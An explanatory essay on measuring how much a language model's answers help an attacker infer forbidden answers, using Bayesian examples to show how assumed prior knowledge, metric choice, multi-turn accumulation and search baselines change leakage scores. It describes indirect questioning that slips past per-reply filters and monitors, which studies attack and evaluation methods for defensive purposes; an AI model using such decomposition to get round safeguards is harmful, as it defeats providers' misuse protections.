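# How an attacker's assumed prior knowledge changes measured misuse leakage

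## What leakage measures, and why it needs an assumed attacker

Misuse leakage is how much a language model's answers help an attacker work out the answer to a forbidden question, meaning one whose correct answer the model's provider does not want the attacker to learn. The attacker can be a person or a system. Providers train their models to refuse dangerous requests and often add filters. Both act on the model's text, while leakage depends on what the attacker can work out from that text. A leakage figure measures the attacker's gain over what they already knew, so it always depends on an assumption about that prior knowledge.

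A safe has a four-digit code, and someone has left a note on the desk giving the last digit as 7. The note's effect depends on what its reader already knows. A stranger who finds it has 1,000 codes left to try instead of 10,000. A former employee who remembers the first three digits has one code left instead of ten, so they can open the safe on the first attempt. The owner, who knows the whole code, learns nothing.

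### Judging responses, or measuring what the attacker learns

Most safeguards sort text into allowed and forbidden. Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023) formalized this in *LLM Censorship*. In their definition, the provider fixes a set of permissible texts, and a filter passes anything in the set and replaces anything else with a permissible text, such as a refusal. Evaluators usually test safeguards in the same yes-or-no way, by reporting the fraction of attack attempts that get the model to write something plainly forbidden.

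This misses help that builds up across replies. Suppose a model has access to the safe's code and is instructed never to state a digit. Someone asks in three separate questions whether the last digit is odd, whether it is greater than 5, and whether it is prime, and the model answers yes each time. A filter that looks for the digit in each reply passes all three, but together they reveal that the digit is 7.

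Pieces of information that are harmless separately can be harmful together. The Obama administration's *Executive Order 13526* (2009) let officials classify a compilation of individually unclassified items if it revealed a connection that met the standard for secrecy and that the separate items did not reveal. *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models* (Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt, 2024) showed experimentally that a strong language model can contribute to a malicious task without ever producing a malicious output. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) tested 17 configurations of automatic monitors, and all of them did poorly at locating where in a conversation the harm begins.

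Even a single reply can reveal information it doesn't state. Fairoze, Mangaokar and colleagues (2026), in *Inadvertent Context Leakage in Language Models*, gave models a secret number to protect and then made ordinary, unrelated requests. A judge who reads only the wording of the replies and doesn't find the number concludes that nothing leaked. An observer who had studied how the same model behaves could often infer digits of the secret from those replies. The secret was private data in the model's instructions rather than hazardous knowledge, but the same gap between observers arises when measuring misuse leakage.

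*Breach By A Thousand Leaks* (Glukhov, Han and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes two kinds of attacker. A "security adversary" wins if the model produces a text from a forbidden set, and otherwise loses. An "inferential adversary" wants to know an answer and can get closer to it by degrees. For the inferential adversary, the paper proposes comparing how strongly the attacker believes in the correct answer before and after talking to the model. The later belief reflects everything the attacker has collected, so the measurement includes the combined effect of several harmless replies. The paper's score, impermissible information leakage (IIL), multiplies the later belief by the logarithm of the ratio of later to earlier belief.

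The attacker in the experiments was a small language model, and the forbidden questions were multiple-choice questions from a public dataset that serves as a proxy for hazardous knowledge. This made the attacker's belief easy to measure as the probability the small model put on each option. The setup is also restrictive, because a person planning real-world misuse does not face four options with one marked correct, and nobody can read probabilities off a person in this way.

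The conference version, *Breach by a Thousand Leaks* (Glukhov, Han and colleagues, 2025), tested more models and drew a comparison with data privacy. Early privacy efforts removed names and other identifiers from datasets and treated the rest as safe to release, which failed because people could combine the remaining data with other data. Others have since adopted the information-theoretic view, including Kaneko and Baldwin (2025) in *Bits Leaked per Query*.

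### Beliefs, odds and bits

The attacker's prior is the set of probabilities they give to the possible answers before seeing the response, and the posterior is the set they give after taking the response into account. For the stranger at the safe, the prior on the correct code is 1 in 10,000 and the posterior is 1 in 1,000.

Bayes' rule gives the step from one to the other, and it is simplest in odds. Odds compare the probability for something with the probability against it, so a probability of 0.2 is odds of 1 to 4. The rule is:

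posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the probability of the response if one answer is correct, divided by its probability if another is. *Introduction to Bayes' rule* (Yudkowsky, 2016) uses the example of a medical test. One patient is sick for every four who are healthy, and the test comes back positive for 90% of the sick and 30% of the healthy. A positive result is therefore three times as probable if the patient is sick, so the odds of sickness rise from 1 to 4 to 3 to 4, and the probability rises from 20% to about 43%. The likelihood ratio of 3 comes from the test, and the starting odds come from what the doctor knew beforehand. With a language model, the likelihood ratio comes from the response, at least for a reader who fully understands it, and the starting odds come from what the attacker already knew.

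Information theory measures information in bits, and one bit halves a set of equally likely possibilities. A decimal digit has ten equally likely values, so learning one digit of the safe's code gives log₂(10), or about 3.32, bits. The three replies about odd, large and prime digits cut the ten values to five, then two, then one. They give 1, 1.32 and 1 bits, which add up to the whole digit. Fairoze and colleagues use the same arithmetic for longer secrets, where a number with N digits holds about 3.32 × N bits and a blind guess succeeds with probability 10 to the power −N.

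Bits can measure a change in odds or a change in probability, and the two are easy to mix up. *odds technical explanation*, a page on the forum LessWrong, gives the example of a belief that rises from 1/3 to 4/5. The odds rise from 1:2 to 4:1, a factor of eight, so the strength of the evidence is 3 bits. The probability rises only by a factor of 2.4, which is 1.26 bits. IIL uses the ratio of probabilities, so it does not measure the strength of the evidence alone.

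An evaluator who wants to rate a system before anyone uses it has to summarize the results of several possible responses. One summary is the expected value, which is the sum of each possible result multiplied by its probability. Another is the maximum, which is the largest possible result. Quantitative information flow, a branch of computer security that measures how much systems reveal about secrets, uses both (Soares, Alvim and Fernandes, 2025, *A new measure for dynamic leakage based on quantitative information flow*). The paper also discusses an example that shows how easily a leakage measure goes wrong.

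In a simplified version of the example, an attacker gives probability 7/8 to answer A and 1/16 each to B and C, and the system reveals only whether A is correct. The attacker's uncertainty, measured as Shannon entropy (roughly, the average number of bits still missing), starts at 0.67 bits. If the response is "A", the uncertainty drops to zero. If the response is "not A", B and C are equally likely, and the uncertainty rises to one bit. The reductions in uncertainty are therefore 0.67 and −0.33 bits. Under the attacker's probabilities, the expected reduction is about 0.54 bits, and the maximum is 0.67 bits.

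The negative figure is odd because the attacker has just learned that their favourite answer was wrong, yet the measure records a loss of information. Soares and colleagues trace the problem to using the attacker's belief both to guide the guess and to judge how good the guess is, so they separate the two uses. In the multiple-choice design, the natural standard for judging the guess is the correct answer, which the evaluator knows. If that answer was B, the attacker's belief in it rose eightfold, from 1/16 to 1/2, which is surely what a provider would worry about. Glukhov and colleagues extend this logic to an attacker who becomes certain of a wrong, permissible answer, which they don't count as a failure of the safeguard.

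### One response, many possible attackers

Leakage depends on both the response and the attacker. *An Algebraic Approach for Reasoning About Information Flow* (2018) defines it for a given prior and system by comparing the attacker's prospects before and after seeing the system's output, either by division or by subtraction. Division gives the same leakage for the stranger and the former employee, because the note on the desk multiplies each one's chance of opening the safe in one try by ten. Subtraction gives 0.0009 for the stranger and 0.9 for the employee.

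A high posterior does not by itself show that the system leaked anything. As *Self-Defense* (2024) points out, an attacker might guess a password because the system leaked information or because the user chose a weak password. Jones and colleagues argue similarly that an attacker who could produce the malicious output alone can trivially "misuse" any model, so an evaluation only makes sense for an attacker with limited abilities.

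An attacker's prior knowledge can also make a harmless answer dangerous. Dwork and Naor (2010), in *On the Difficulties of Disclosure Prevention in Statistical Databases*, imagine that a person's exact height is sensitive and that a database gives out average heights by nationality. Someone who knows that Terry Gross is two inches shorter than the average Lithuanian woman can use the database to compute Gross's height. Someone without that side fact learns almost nothing about Gross. Dwork and Naor proved, under some technical conditions, that a side fact of this kind exists for any useful database. The proof needs only one such attacker, whom they call "arguably contrived", so it doesn't show how common such attackers are. It does rule out calling an answer safe for every conceivable reader. They concluded that any discussion of limiting disclosure "must address auxiliary information", meaning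 whatever the attacker knows from elsewhere.

The evaluator never sees that auxiliary information. A provider sees requests and perhaps an account history, but neither shows how probable the user thought each answer was before asking. Using a language model as the attacker makes the prior observable, but only for that model, and someone had to choose the model. In the 2024 experiments, with the same method on the same biology questions, average IIL was 0.95 for one small attacker model and 0.59 for another, with standard errors of 0.22 and 0.09, so the gap could partly be noise. It could also reflect skill at asking questions and interpreting answers as much as prior knowledge. Glukhov and colleagues caution that their attacker models are hard to compare because they differ in capability and start from different probabilities.

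The choice of questions can also fix the attacker's starting point, though less visibly. In the 2025 version, the researchers left out questions on which the attacker model was already nearly certain of some option (above roughly 0.97), which removes most of the cases where there was little left to learn. In *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse*, Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues (2025) filtered more heavily. To measure how much a strong model adds to what a weak, unguarded one can do, they kept only questions that weak models got wrong in at least four out of five runs, that safety-trained models refused, and on which several strong models agreed. This left 50 biology questions out of 4,800 candidates. The resulting figures describe an attacker who begins close to random guessing. That is reasonable to measure, but a better-informed attacker would have started out more accurate on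 many of the same questions.

The simplest approach is to measure leakage against one attacker. Brown and colleagues built their main results on a single weak model, though they also tried other freely downloadable models and found similar gains. An evaluator can instead average over many attackers, weighting each by how common it is thought to be, or use the attacker for whom leakage is largest. The formal guarantee in the 2025 paper takes this maximum over a collection of priors. In the safe example, if 98 of every 100 people who might read the note are strangers, one is the former employee and one is the owner, the expected gain in the chance of opening the safe at the first try is 0.98 × 0.0009 + 0.01 × 0.9 + 0.01 × 0, or about 0.01. The maximum is 0.9, about ninety times as large. If the evaluator doesn't know about the former employee and so leaves that person out, the maximum falls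 to 0.0009.

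## How much the same answer leaks to a novice and to an expert

Suppose a forbidden question has four options, and a response to it is 20 times as probable if the correct option is true as it would be if any particular wrong option were true. Four attackers read the response, each with different beliefs beforehand. The novice knows nothing about the subject and gives each option a probability of 0.25. The half-informed attacker gives the correct option 0.50, and the expert gives it 0.95. The last attacker is confidently wrong, giving one wrong option 0.94 and each of the other three, including the correct one, 0.02. For simplicity, we assume that all four understand the response equally well, though real novices and experts might not.

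Bayes' rule multiplies each attacker's odds on the correct option by 20. The novice's odds go from 1:3 to 20:3, which is a probability of 0.87. The half-informed attacker goes from 1:1 to 20:1 (0.95), the expert from 19:1 to 380:1 (0.997), and the confidently wrong attacker from 1:49 to 20:49 (0.29). All four gain the same amount in log-odds, log₂(20) or about 4.32 bits, but their probabilities rise by different amounts. An evaluator therefore has to choose a measure, such as the change in log-odds or in probability, before saying how much leaked to each attacker.

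### Why IIL weights the ratio by the posterior

Glukhov and colleagues settled on IIL after rejecting two simpler scores. One was the change in accuracy, meaning how much more often the attacker's favourite option is correct after the response. This score is too coarse because it doesn't measure changes in confidence. The half-informed attacker favours the correct option both before and after the response, so their accuracy stays the same even though their probability of being wrong drops from 1 in 2 to 1 in 21.

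The other score was the logarithm of the posterior divided by the prior. It does register confidence, but it gives equal scores to two very different attackers. One goes from 0.1 to 0.9 on the correct answer, and the other goes from 0.001 to 0.009. Both beliefs grew ninefold, so both score log₂(9), or 3.17 bits. Yet the attacker at 0.9 is close to having the answer, while the attacker at 0.009 still thinks it is almost certainly wrong. Multiplying by the posterior separates them:

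IIL = posterior × log₂(posterior / prior)

The rise to 0.9 now scores 2.85 bits and the rise to 0.009 scores 0.03. If a question has several forbidden answers, the same quantity is summed over all of them. (Summing over the permissible answers too would lead to mutual information, a more common measure.)

The weighting is a judgement about risk and does not follow from probability theory. An evaluator could also distinguish the two cases by their odds. Going from 0.1 to 0.9 multiplies the odds by 81, while going from 0.001 to 0.009 multiplies them by only about 9, so the first change takes about twice as many bits of evidence. But a score based on odds alone would give the novice and the expert identical leakage in the 20-to-1 example, and the score was meant to measure what each attacker gained.

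The weighting also affects how misleading responses score. If a response favours one wrong option 20 to 1 over each of the other options, the novice's belief in the correct option falls from 0.25 to 0.04. The log ratio is −2.52 bits, but IIL is only −0.11 because it weights the log ratio by the small posterior. When this response is averaged with the helpful one from the main example, the log ratio is −0.36 bits and IIL is +0.73, so only IIL indicates that the pair leaked anything overall. A provider should probably prefer IIL here, since misleading an attacker about one question doesn't undo the help they got with another.

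The novice's IIL is lowest, at −0.13 bits, when their belief in the correct answer falls to about 0.09. Oddly, if belief falls further, to 0.01, IIL rises back to −0.05. *A Note on Confirmation and Matthew Properties* discusses a condition that rules this out: of two hypotheses with the same prior, the one that ends up more probable must get the higher score. IIL breaks this condition only for badly misled attackers, whose scores are so close to zero that this hardly affects an average.

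### The same response, scored for four attackers

| Attacker | Prior | Posterior | Log ratio (bits) | Gain in probability | IIL (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidently wrong | 0.02 | 0.29 | 3.86 | 0.27 | 1.12 |
| Novice | 0.25 | 0.87 | 1.80 | 0.62 | 1.56 |
| Half-informed | 0.50 | 0.95 | 0.93 | 0.45 | 0.89 |
| Expert | 0.95 | 0.997 | 0.07 | 0.05 | 0.07 |

The response leaks about 22 times as much to the novice as to the expert, as measured by IIL. An evaluator who tested the model only against the expert would call the response nearly harmless.

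IIL rises and then falls as the attacker's prior increases. At a prior of 0.001 it is 0.08 bits, because even 20-to-1 evidence raises the attacker's belief only to 0.02. It rises steeply to 0.68 bits at a prior of 0.01 and 1.72 at 0.05, and peaks at about 1.92 near 0.10. It then declines more slowly, to 1.56 at 0.25, 0.89 at 0.50 and 0.38 at 0.75, and reaches zero for an attacker who was already certain. This happens because a higher prior raises the posterior that weights the log ratio, but lowers the log ratio itself by leaving less room for the belief to multiply.

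The prior at which IIL peaks depends on how strongly the response favours the correct option. For a response that favours it 4 to 1, IIL is highest at a prior of about 0.27, close to the novice's. For a 100-to-1 response, it is highest at about 0.03, which on a four-option question is the prior of someone who starts out believing something false. The type of attacker to whom a response leaks most therefore depends on the response.

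Different kinds of attacker can also produce the same IIL figure. An attacker whose probability for the correct answer rises from 0.038 to 0.44 scores 1.56 bits, the same as the novice, but still thinks that answer is more likely wrong than right. Averages are even more ambiguous, since an average of 0.89 bits could come from attackers who are all half-informed or from a mixture of about 55% novices and 45% experts.

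### Rival measures and the rankings they give

The attackers rank differently in each column of the table, except that the expert is always last. By log ratio, the confidently wrong attacker gains most, followed by the novice and then the half-informed attacker. By gain in probability, the novice is first, the half-informed attacker second and the confidently wrong attacker third. By IIL, the novice is again first, but the confidently wrong attacker is second and the half-informed attacker third.

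The results change more drastically if we assume that an attacker acts only when at least 90% sure of the answer. The half-informed attacker crosses this threshold, going from 0.50 to 0.95. The novice reaches only 0.87, and the expert was already above the threshold before asking. Counting the attackers who cross would therefore attribute all the harm to the half-informed attacker. This method suits cases where an attacker must commit to a single attempt, but it is sensitive to the exact threshold, since the novice would also cross at 0.85.

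The disagreement arises from comparing attackers, and some of it disappears when an evaluator compares two systems against the same attacker. *An Algebraic Approach for Reasoning About Information Flow* notes that for any prior, leakage by division and leakage by subtraction agree on which of two systems leaks more, because both start from the same figure. An evaluator who only needs to know which of two models leaks more to a novice can use either measure.

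Philosophers of science have a closely related problem in measuring how strongly a piece of evidence supports a hypothesis, and they have proposed many measures that don't agree. Fitelson (1999), in *The Plurality of Bayesian Measures of Confirmation and the Problem of Measure Sensitivity*, pointed out that many arguments in the field depend on an unstated choice of measure. Broessel (2013), in *The Problem of Measure Sensitivity Redux*, considered more measures and found that none of them makes all the important arguments valid. This gives some reason to doubt that leakage has one correct measure.

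On the case that motivated IIL, though, this literature mostly agrees with it. *Is there a place in Bayesian confirmation theory for the Reverse Matthew Effect?* (2018) considers two hypotheses whose probabilities are multiplied by the same factor by the same evidence. According to all the standard measures, the initially less probable hypothesis gets no more support than the other. The plain log ratio scores the two equally, while IIL gives the less probable one a lower score.

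Most of these measures need a prior. *A Logic for Reasoning about Evidence* identifies the logarithm of the likelihood ratio as an exception, but it works only for comparing a hypothesis with its negation. Here the negation is "one of the other three options is correct", which is not a single hypothesis, so reporting only the likelihood ratio does not avoid the prior.

The 20-to-1 example hides this difficulty, because the response favours the correct option equally over every wrong one. Suppose instead that the response counts 20 to 1 against two of the wrong options but fits the third wrong option just as well as the correct one. Three attackers all give the correct option 0.25:

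- One spreads the rest evenly and ends at 0.48, with an IIL of 0.44 bits.
- One had put 0.73 on the wrong option that survives. This attacker stays at about 0.25 and gains almost nothing.
- One had put only 0.01 on that option and 0.37 on each of the two that the response counts against. This attacker ends at 0.84, with an IIL of 1.47 bits.

To calculate leakage, the evaluator sometimes needs to know which wrong answers the attacker found plausible, as well as the attacker's prior on the correct answer.

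The expert's low score is open to challenge too. Their belief rises by only 0.05, but their probability of being wrong falls from 1 in 20 to 1 in 381. If a mistake would have serious consequences, that reduction could be worth more than what any other attacker learned from the response. Quantitative information flow handles this with a gain function, which, as Soares and colleagues explain, assigns a value to each action the attacker might take for each possible secret. Suppose acting on the correct answer is worth 1, acting on a wrong answer is worth −9, and doing nothing is worth 0. Acting is then better than doing nothing only when belief is above 0.9, as with the threshold. The half-informed attacker's expected value rises from 0 to 0.52, and the expert's rises from 0.50 to 0.97. The expert gains nearly as much as the half-informed attacker, although their IIL scores differ by a factor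 of almost 13.

### The confidently wrong attacker

Attackers who believe something false are hard to score. *Belief in Information Flow* (Clarkson, Myers and Schneider, 2005) introduces such attackers with the example of a password that is A, B or C. A usually reliable informant has told the attacker that it is A, so the attacker assigns A a probability of 0.98 and B and C 0.01 each, then tries A. If the password is A, the system accepts the guess and the attacker's belief in A rises from 0.98 to 1, a log ratio of 0.03 bits. If the password is C, the same program rejects the same guess, B and C become equally likely to the attacker, and the belief in C rises from 0.01 to 0.5, a log ratio of 5.64 bits.

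Hussein (2012), in *Refining a Quantitative Information Flow Metric*, found this result implausible because a choice among three passwords holds only log₂(3), or 1.58, bits, while the measured leak from a single check is 5.64 bits. IIL also exceeds the limit, at 2.82 bits. Clarkson and colleagues had already replied, in effect, that correcting a badly mistaken belief takes more information than informing someone with an open mind. Hussein asked where the extra information would come from, and suggested replacing the log ratio with log₂(1 + posterior) − log₂(1 + prior), which always lies between −1 and 1. The rejected guess then scores 0.57. In the 20-to-1 example, the formula gives 0.34 for the confidently wrong attacker, 0.58 for the novice, 0.38 for the half-informed attacker and 0.03 for the expert. Ranking the attackers by gain in probability gives the same order.

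Both positions are reasonable because they use the number for different purposes. Hussein wants it to show how much searching remains, and a figure larger than the size of the secret is useless for that. Clarkson and colleagues want each bit to mean that the attacker has become twice as likely to guess correctly. When the probability of a correct guess rises from 0.01 to 0.5, it increases fiftyfold, which is about 5.64 bits. The attacker's false belief was protecting the secret, and the response removed some of that protection. The larger figure therefore seems defensible for misuse leakage, as long as nobody reads it as the amount of hazardous knowledge in the response.

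The log ratio has no upper limit unless there is a limit on how wrong a prior can be. Clarkson and colleagues therefore suggest considering only attackers who give every possibility at least some fixed fraction of the probability it would have under a uniform prior. Bayes' rule can never raise a prior of exactly zero, and *Practical Issues in Constructing a Bayes' Belief Network* (2013) stresses the difference between "almost certain" and "absolutely certain". An attacker who starts at 0.001 reaches 0.02 after one independent 20-to-1 response, 0.29 after two and 0.89 after three. An evaluator who rounds small priors down to zero would therefore miss leakage to attackers who ask several questions.

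IIL also depends only on the probabilities an attacker gives the correct option before and after the answer, so it can be equal for attackers in quite different situations. In the 20-to-1 example, the confidently wrong attacker ends with 0.29 on the correct option and 0.68 on their old favourite. Suppose a second attacker also started with 0.02 on the correct option but divided the remaining 0.98 evenly among the other three. They too end with 0.29 on the correct option and have the same IIL of 1.12 bits, but each wrong option is now at 0.24. If both had to choose now, the second attacker would pick the correct option and the first would still pick a wrong one.

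Under the gain function from the previous example, the confidently wrong attacker gave a false answer a probability of 0.94, which was high enough to act on. The attack would have failed, for a loss of 9. After the response, that probability fell to 0.68 and the attacker held back. Measured by the attacker's own gain function, avoiding this loss is the largest benefit that any of the four attackers received. The provider may see little immediate harm in it, since the attack would have failed anyway, but an attacker who has stopped trusting a false answer may go on looking for the true one.

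### Several answers in a row

Attackers can ask more than once. Suppose the novice receives three independent answers, each favouring the correct option 4 to 1 over every other option. The answers are independent if, once the correct option is fixed, one answer doesn't change the probability of another. *An Algebraic Approach for Reasoning About Information Flow* combines independent outputs by multiplying their likelihoods, so the three answers are equivalent to a single answer that favours the correct option 64 to 1.

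| Step | Belief in the correct option | Log ratio (bits) | IIL (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First answer | 0.25 to 0.57 | 1.19 | 0.68 |
| Second answer | 0.57 to 0.84 | 0.56 | 0.47 |
| Third answer | 0.84 to 0.96 | 0.18 | 0.17 |
| Sum of the steps | | 1.93 | 1.33 |
| Start to finish | 0.25 to 0.96 | 1.93 | 1.85 |

Clarkson and colleagues proved that the log ratios add up exactly over any sequence in which each posterior becomes the next prior. In their password example, the attacker gains 5.64 bits when the system rejects A. If the attacker then tries B and the system rejects that too, the attacker gains one more bit. The total of 6.64 bits equals the log ratio for moving directly from 0.01 to certainty.

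The IIL figures for the individual steps don't sum to the start-to-finish figure, because each step has its own weight. The first answer's log ratio is multiplied by 0.57, the novice's belief at that point, whereas the start-to-finish calculation multiplies every log ratio by the final belief, 0.96. Summing the steps therefore understates the contribution of early answers that turned out to be important.

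An evaluator might also score each answer separately, assuming a fresh novice every time. Each answer then leaks 0.68 bits, for a total of 2.04 bits over three answers. That total is impossible for a single person, because a novice who goes from 0.25 to certainty gains only 2 bits. This method can also undercount. After two answers it gives 1.36 bits, but the start-to-finish figure is 1.48.

The right figure depends on what the evaluator wants to know. The start-to-finish figure of 1.85 bits measures how much one novice learned from the whole conversation. A monitor deciding whether to allow a third answer needs the figure for that step, 0.17 bits, which applies to a reader who has already reached 0.84 and is no longer much of a novice. The fresh-novice total of 2.04 bits is correct for three unconnected people who each saw one answer. The stepwise sum of 1.33 bits doesn't seem to measure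 anything a provider would naturally want to know.

Stepwise scores also make it hard to say which answer was responsible. If the novice reads a 4-to-1 answer first and a 20-to-1 answer second, the 4-to-1 answer scores 0.68 bits, but in the opposite order it scores 0.14. The attacker ends at 0.96 either way. A provider that used these scores to find its most dangerous answers would tend to pick the ones that came early.

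The gap between the summed leakage of the steps and the total leakage can disappear when averaged over many possible conversations. Glukhov and colleagues prove that expected IIL obeys a chain rule, meaning that the expected leakage of a sequence is the sum of the expected leakage at each step, given what came before. This holds because someone who reasons by Bayes' rule can't expect the next answer to move their belief in a particular direction, so the later weights, averaged with the attacker's own probabilities, equal the earlier ones. This equality fails in a single conversation, or in an average over conversations in which the answers consistently point towards the truth.

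Independence is a strong assumption too. If the second and third answers only restate the first, the novice stays at 0.57, with an IIL of 0.68 bits. An evaluator who multiplied the three likelihood ratios anyway would report 1.85 bits. Answers can also leak more together than they do separately, for example when each supplies half of a calculation, so an evaluator can't assume that dependence reduces leakage.

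A more direct approach is to measure the attacker's success after the whole sequence. *Fresh Keys, Stale Secrets* (2026), a privacy study of numbers that leak through a firm's prompts to a language model, does this with a hit rate. An estimate of a profit margin counts as a hit if it is within 5 percentage points, and an estimate of a unit cost if it is within 10%. The study compares the attacker's hit rate after one prompt with the rate after 16 linked prompts and calls the difference the history gain. A test of single prompts measures only the first rate. For single prompts, the study also subtracts the hit rate of an attacker who uses only prior knowledge.

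### How the founding experiments handled priors

In the experiments that introduced IIL, Glukhov and colleagues measured the attacker model's beliefs directly, so they didn't have to assume a likelihood ratio. They did this once before the questions and once after, so each figure covers the whole run of up to six exchanges. The priors were whatever beliefs the attacker models started with.

However, the 2025 experiments kept only priors where the entropy of the attacker model's initial probabilities exceeded 0.25. The researchers did this for realism and to remove outliers. The expert in the 20-to-1 example would pass, with an entropy of about 0.37 bits, but an expert who started at 0.98 would not.

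An attacker model can have low entropy and still be wrong. If it puts 0.98 probability on a wrong option, the filter excludes the question, as it would for an expert, even though that question might have produced one of the highest scores in the dataset. According to the paper, the model's first guess was typically right more often on the excluded questions. The filter therefore probably raised the average score by removing cases with almost nothing left to leak, but it may also have removed a few very large gains.

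The same ambiguity complicates one of the findings. The researchers used the attacker model's initial entropy as a rough indicator of a question's difficulty, and found that the more uncertain the model was at first, the less information it tended to gain. In the 20-to-1 example, the relationship runs the other way for the three attackers who aren't misled. Their initial entropies are 0.37 bits for the expert, 1.79 for the half-informed attacker and 2 for the novice, and their IIL rises in the same order.

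There are at least two possible explanations. Uncertain questions may be harder, so that the attacker model asks worse questions about them or the model under test gives weaker answers. Some of the low-entropy cases may also have been confidently wrong attackers with a lot to gain. The confidently wrong attacker in the example has an initial entropy of 0.42 bits, almost the same as the expert's, but 16 times the expert's IIL. The correlation alone can't distinguish between these explanations. The researchers suggest that the accuracy of the model under test may have played a part, and biology remained an outlier in their regression.

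One biology question that they describe in detail shows how much a false belief can add to the score. The attacker model began with 10% on the correct option and 84% on a wrong one. After its questions it had 98.5% on the correct option, an IIL of about 3.25 bits. A model that started with 25% on every option and ended at the same 98.5% would have scored 1.95 bits, so about 1.3 of the 3.25 bits are there because the attacker model started below an even guess. The score is accurate for that model, which did learn the answer. But a reader who took 3.25 bits as typical of what an uninformed person would gain would overestimate that gain by two thirds.

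The researchers also reported a success rate, the share of initially wrong answers that became right. This rate leaves out every question the attacker model could already answer. In the 20-to-1 example, it would leave out the half-informed attacker and the expert, and it would count the confidently wrong attacker as a failure because their favourite option is still wrong.

Attacker models with different priors are hard to compare with each other. Two ways of questioning can be compared more reliably if the same attacker model tries both on the same questions, because it then starts from the same beliefs. In 2024, Glukhov and colleagues compared indirect questioning with an existing jailbreaking method, which tries to get a forbidden answer outright. On the biology questions, indirect questioning had an average IIL of 0.95 and 0.59 for the two attacker models, compared with 0.43 and 0.28 for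 the jailbreak. On chemistry, the averages were 0.48 and 0.38 for indirect questioning and 0.32 and 0.16 for the jailbreak. All of these differences were statistically significant except the one between 0.48 and 0.32. Indirect questioning had the higher average with both attacker models, but the size of its advantage depended on the model. On biology, it was 0.52 for one and 0.31 for the other.

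## What the attacker could have learned without the model

The original experiments took the prior from the attacker model as it was before its first query. Glukhov and colleagues describe the baseline as the attacker's ability to answer "before, or without" the attack. The two are the same for a small language model with no search engine, because it gains no new information without the attack. But a person who can't use the target model will turn to a search engine, a library or another model, and may then know a good deal more than before.

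The attacker's current prior is what they believe before using the model. Their attainable prior is what they would believe if they put the same effort into other sources instead. It is strictly a posterior, but it takes the prior's place in the formula. Leakage from the current prior measures everything the attacker learned while using the model, while leakage from the attainable prior measures only the part they would not have learned from those other sources.

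In the 20-to-1 example, the response raises the novice's belief in the correct option from 0.25 to 0.87, a leak of 1.56 bits from the current prior. If the fact that helped them is on the first page of a search, and reading that page instead would have raised their belief to 0.85, the IIL from the attainable prior is 0.87 × log₂(0.87 / 0.85), or about 0.03 bits. This is more than 50 times smaller, although the novice and the response are the same. A teacher would want the larger figure, but a provider deciding whether to refuse should use the smaller one, because a refusal would only send the novice to the search engine.

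The second calculation can give a negative score. If searching would have taken the novice to 0.95, the score is −0.11 bits, because the novice chose the worse source. An evaluator can largely avoid this by letting the attacker use the model and the search engine together, and comparing the result with the result from the search engine alone.

### Public facts that are hard to reach

The attainable prior depends on what a particular attacker would find with a given amount of effort. A fact can be public but hard to find, so the search-page argument does not extend to all public information.

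Suppose the forbidden answer follows from three independent facts in three unrelated documents, and each fact favours the correct option 4 to 1. Together, the facts raise the novice's probability for the correct option from 0.25 to 0.96. If the model supplies all three in an afternoon, the leakage is 1.85 bits from the current prior. If the novice could have found one of them in an afternoon of searching, the attainable prior is 0.57 and the leakage is 0.71 bits. The leakage falls to 0.17 bits if the novice could have found two, and to zero only if the novice could have found all three. The facts are equally public in each case, so their being on the internet isn't enough to determine how much the model leaked.

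Some facts are easy to find only for people who already know what to look for. Suppose one web page would raise any reader's prior to 0.85, but finding it requires a technical term that novices have never heard. A specialist can find it in a minute, while a novice who searches all afternoon stays at 0.25. The novice's attainable prior then equals their current one, so a response that states the fact leaks the full 1.56 bits whichever prior is used. Expertise therefore affects the calculation through both what attackers already know and what they can find.

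This case also shows that an evaluator who scores only the response can miss leakage that appears after the conversation ends. If the model mentions the technical term only in passing, and the term favours no option over any other, the novice is still at 0.25 after reading it and the IIL is zero. If the novice then searches for the term and finds the page, they reach 0.85, which is a leakage of 1.50 bits compared with searching unaided.

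Leakage is even harder to measure when an answer only saves time. Suppose the model takes ten minutes to bring the novice to a belief that ten hours of searching would also have produced. If the novice is allowed ten minutes without the model, the attainable prior is about 0.25 and the response leaks a lot, but if the novice is allowed ten hours, it leaks nothing. The phrase "the same effort" in the definition implies ten minutes, but an evaluator could reasonably object that a determined attacker has ten hours.

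The objection is much weaker when a project needs many answers. Finding 40 answers of this kind takes under seven hours with the model and 400 hours with the search engine. An attacker with 20 hours could get all 40 with the model but only two without it. An evaluator who tested each question separately, allowing 20 hours for each, would find no leakage on any of them, so the time budget has to cover the whole project. Reporting the hours saved is probably also clearer than converting them into bits, since an attacker with 400 hours ends up knowing the same things either way.

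### Choosing the baseline

Evaluators rarely estimate what prior knowledge each attacker could have gained without the model. Instead, they pick a baseline, commonly one where the attacker has no resources, can use the internet, or can use another model.

A baseline with no resources is the attacker's current prior. It is easy to measure, but using it means counting everything the attacker learns as leakage from the model, including what they could have found on the first page of search results. It gives a reasonable upper estimate of leakage when the model's answers are the attacker's only new source, but it is a poor guide to what a refusal would achieve.

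*Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) notes that studies of chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and cyber risks typically compare a model's outputs with what internet searches provide, sometimes without saying so. Trials make this comparison by giving a control group the internet but not the model. Amazon uses the same comparison in its *Frontier Model Safety Framework* (February 2025), which sets out when the company will add safeguards against severe misuse. For weapons of mass destruction, a model crosses the threshold only if it gives non-experts "material uplift (beyond other publicly available research or tools)".

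The wording of Amazon's threshold leaves open whether "tools" include other companies' models. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) points out that Microsoft's framework of the same month is more explicit and includes open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. A model that far outperforms a search engine but only matches an open-weight model would give material uplift under Amazon's threshold only if other companies' models don't count as tools.

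The remaining baseline is a weaker or less guarded model. Brown and colleagues define it for a set of malicious tasks:

uplift = success rate with the strong model − success rate with the weak model

Here the strong model refuses harmful requests when asked directly, and the weak one complies but is less capable. The attacker may also use the weak model when attempting the tasks with the strong model's help.

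This baseline assumes that the attacker would use the weaker model, but Williams and colleagues doubt that attackers always would. A would-be attacker may not know that a more helpful model exists, or may find it difficult to set up, particularly if it has to be downloaded and needs its own hardware. As in the technical-term problem, releasing an open-weight model does not change the attainable prior of a novice who has never heard of it.

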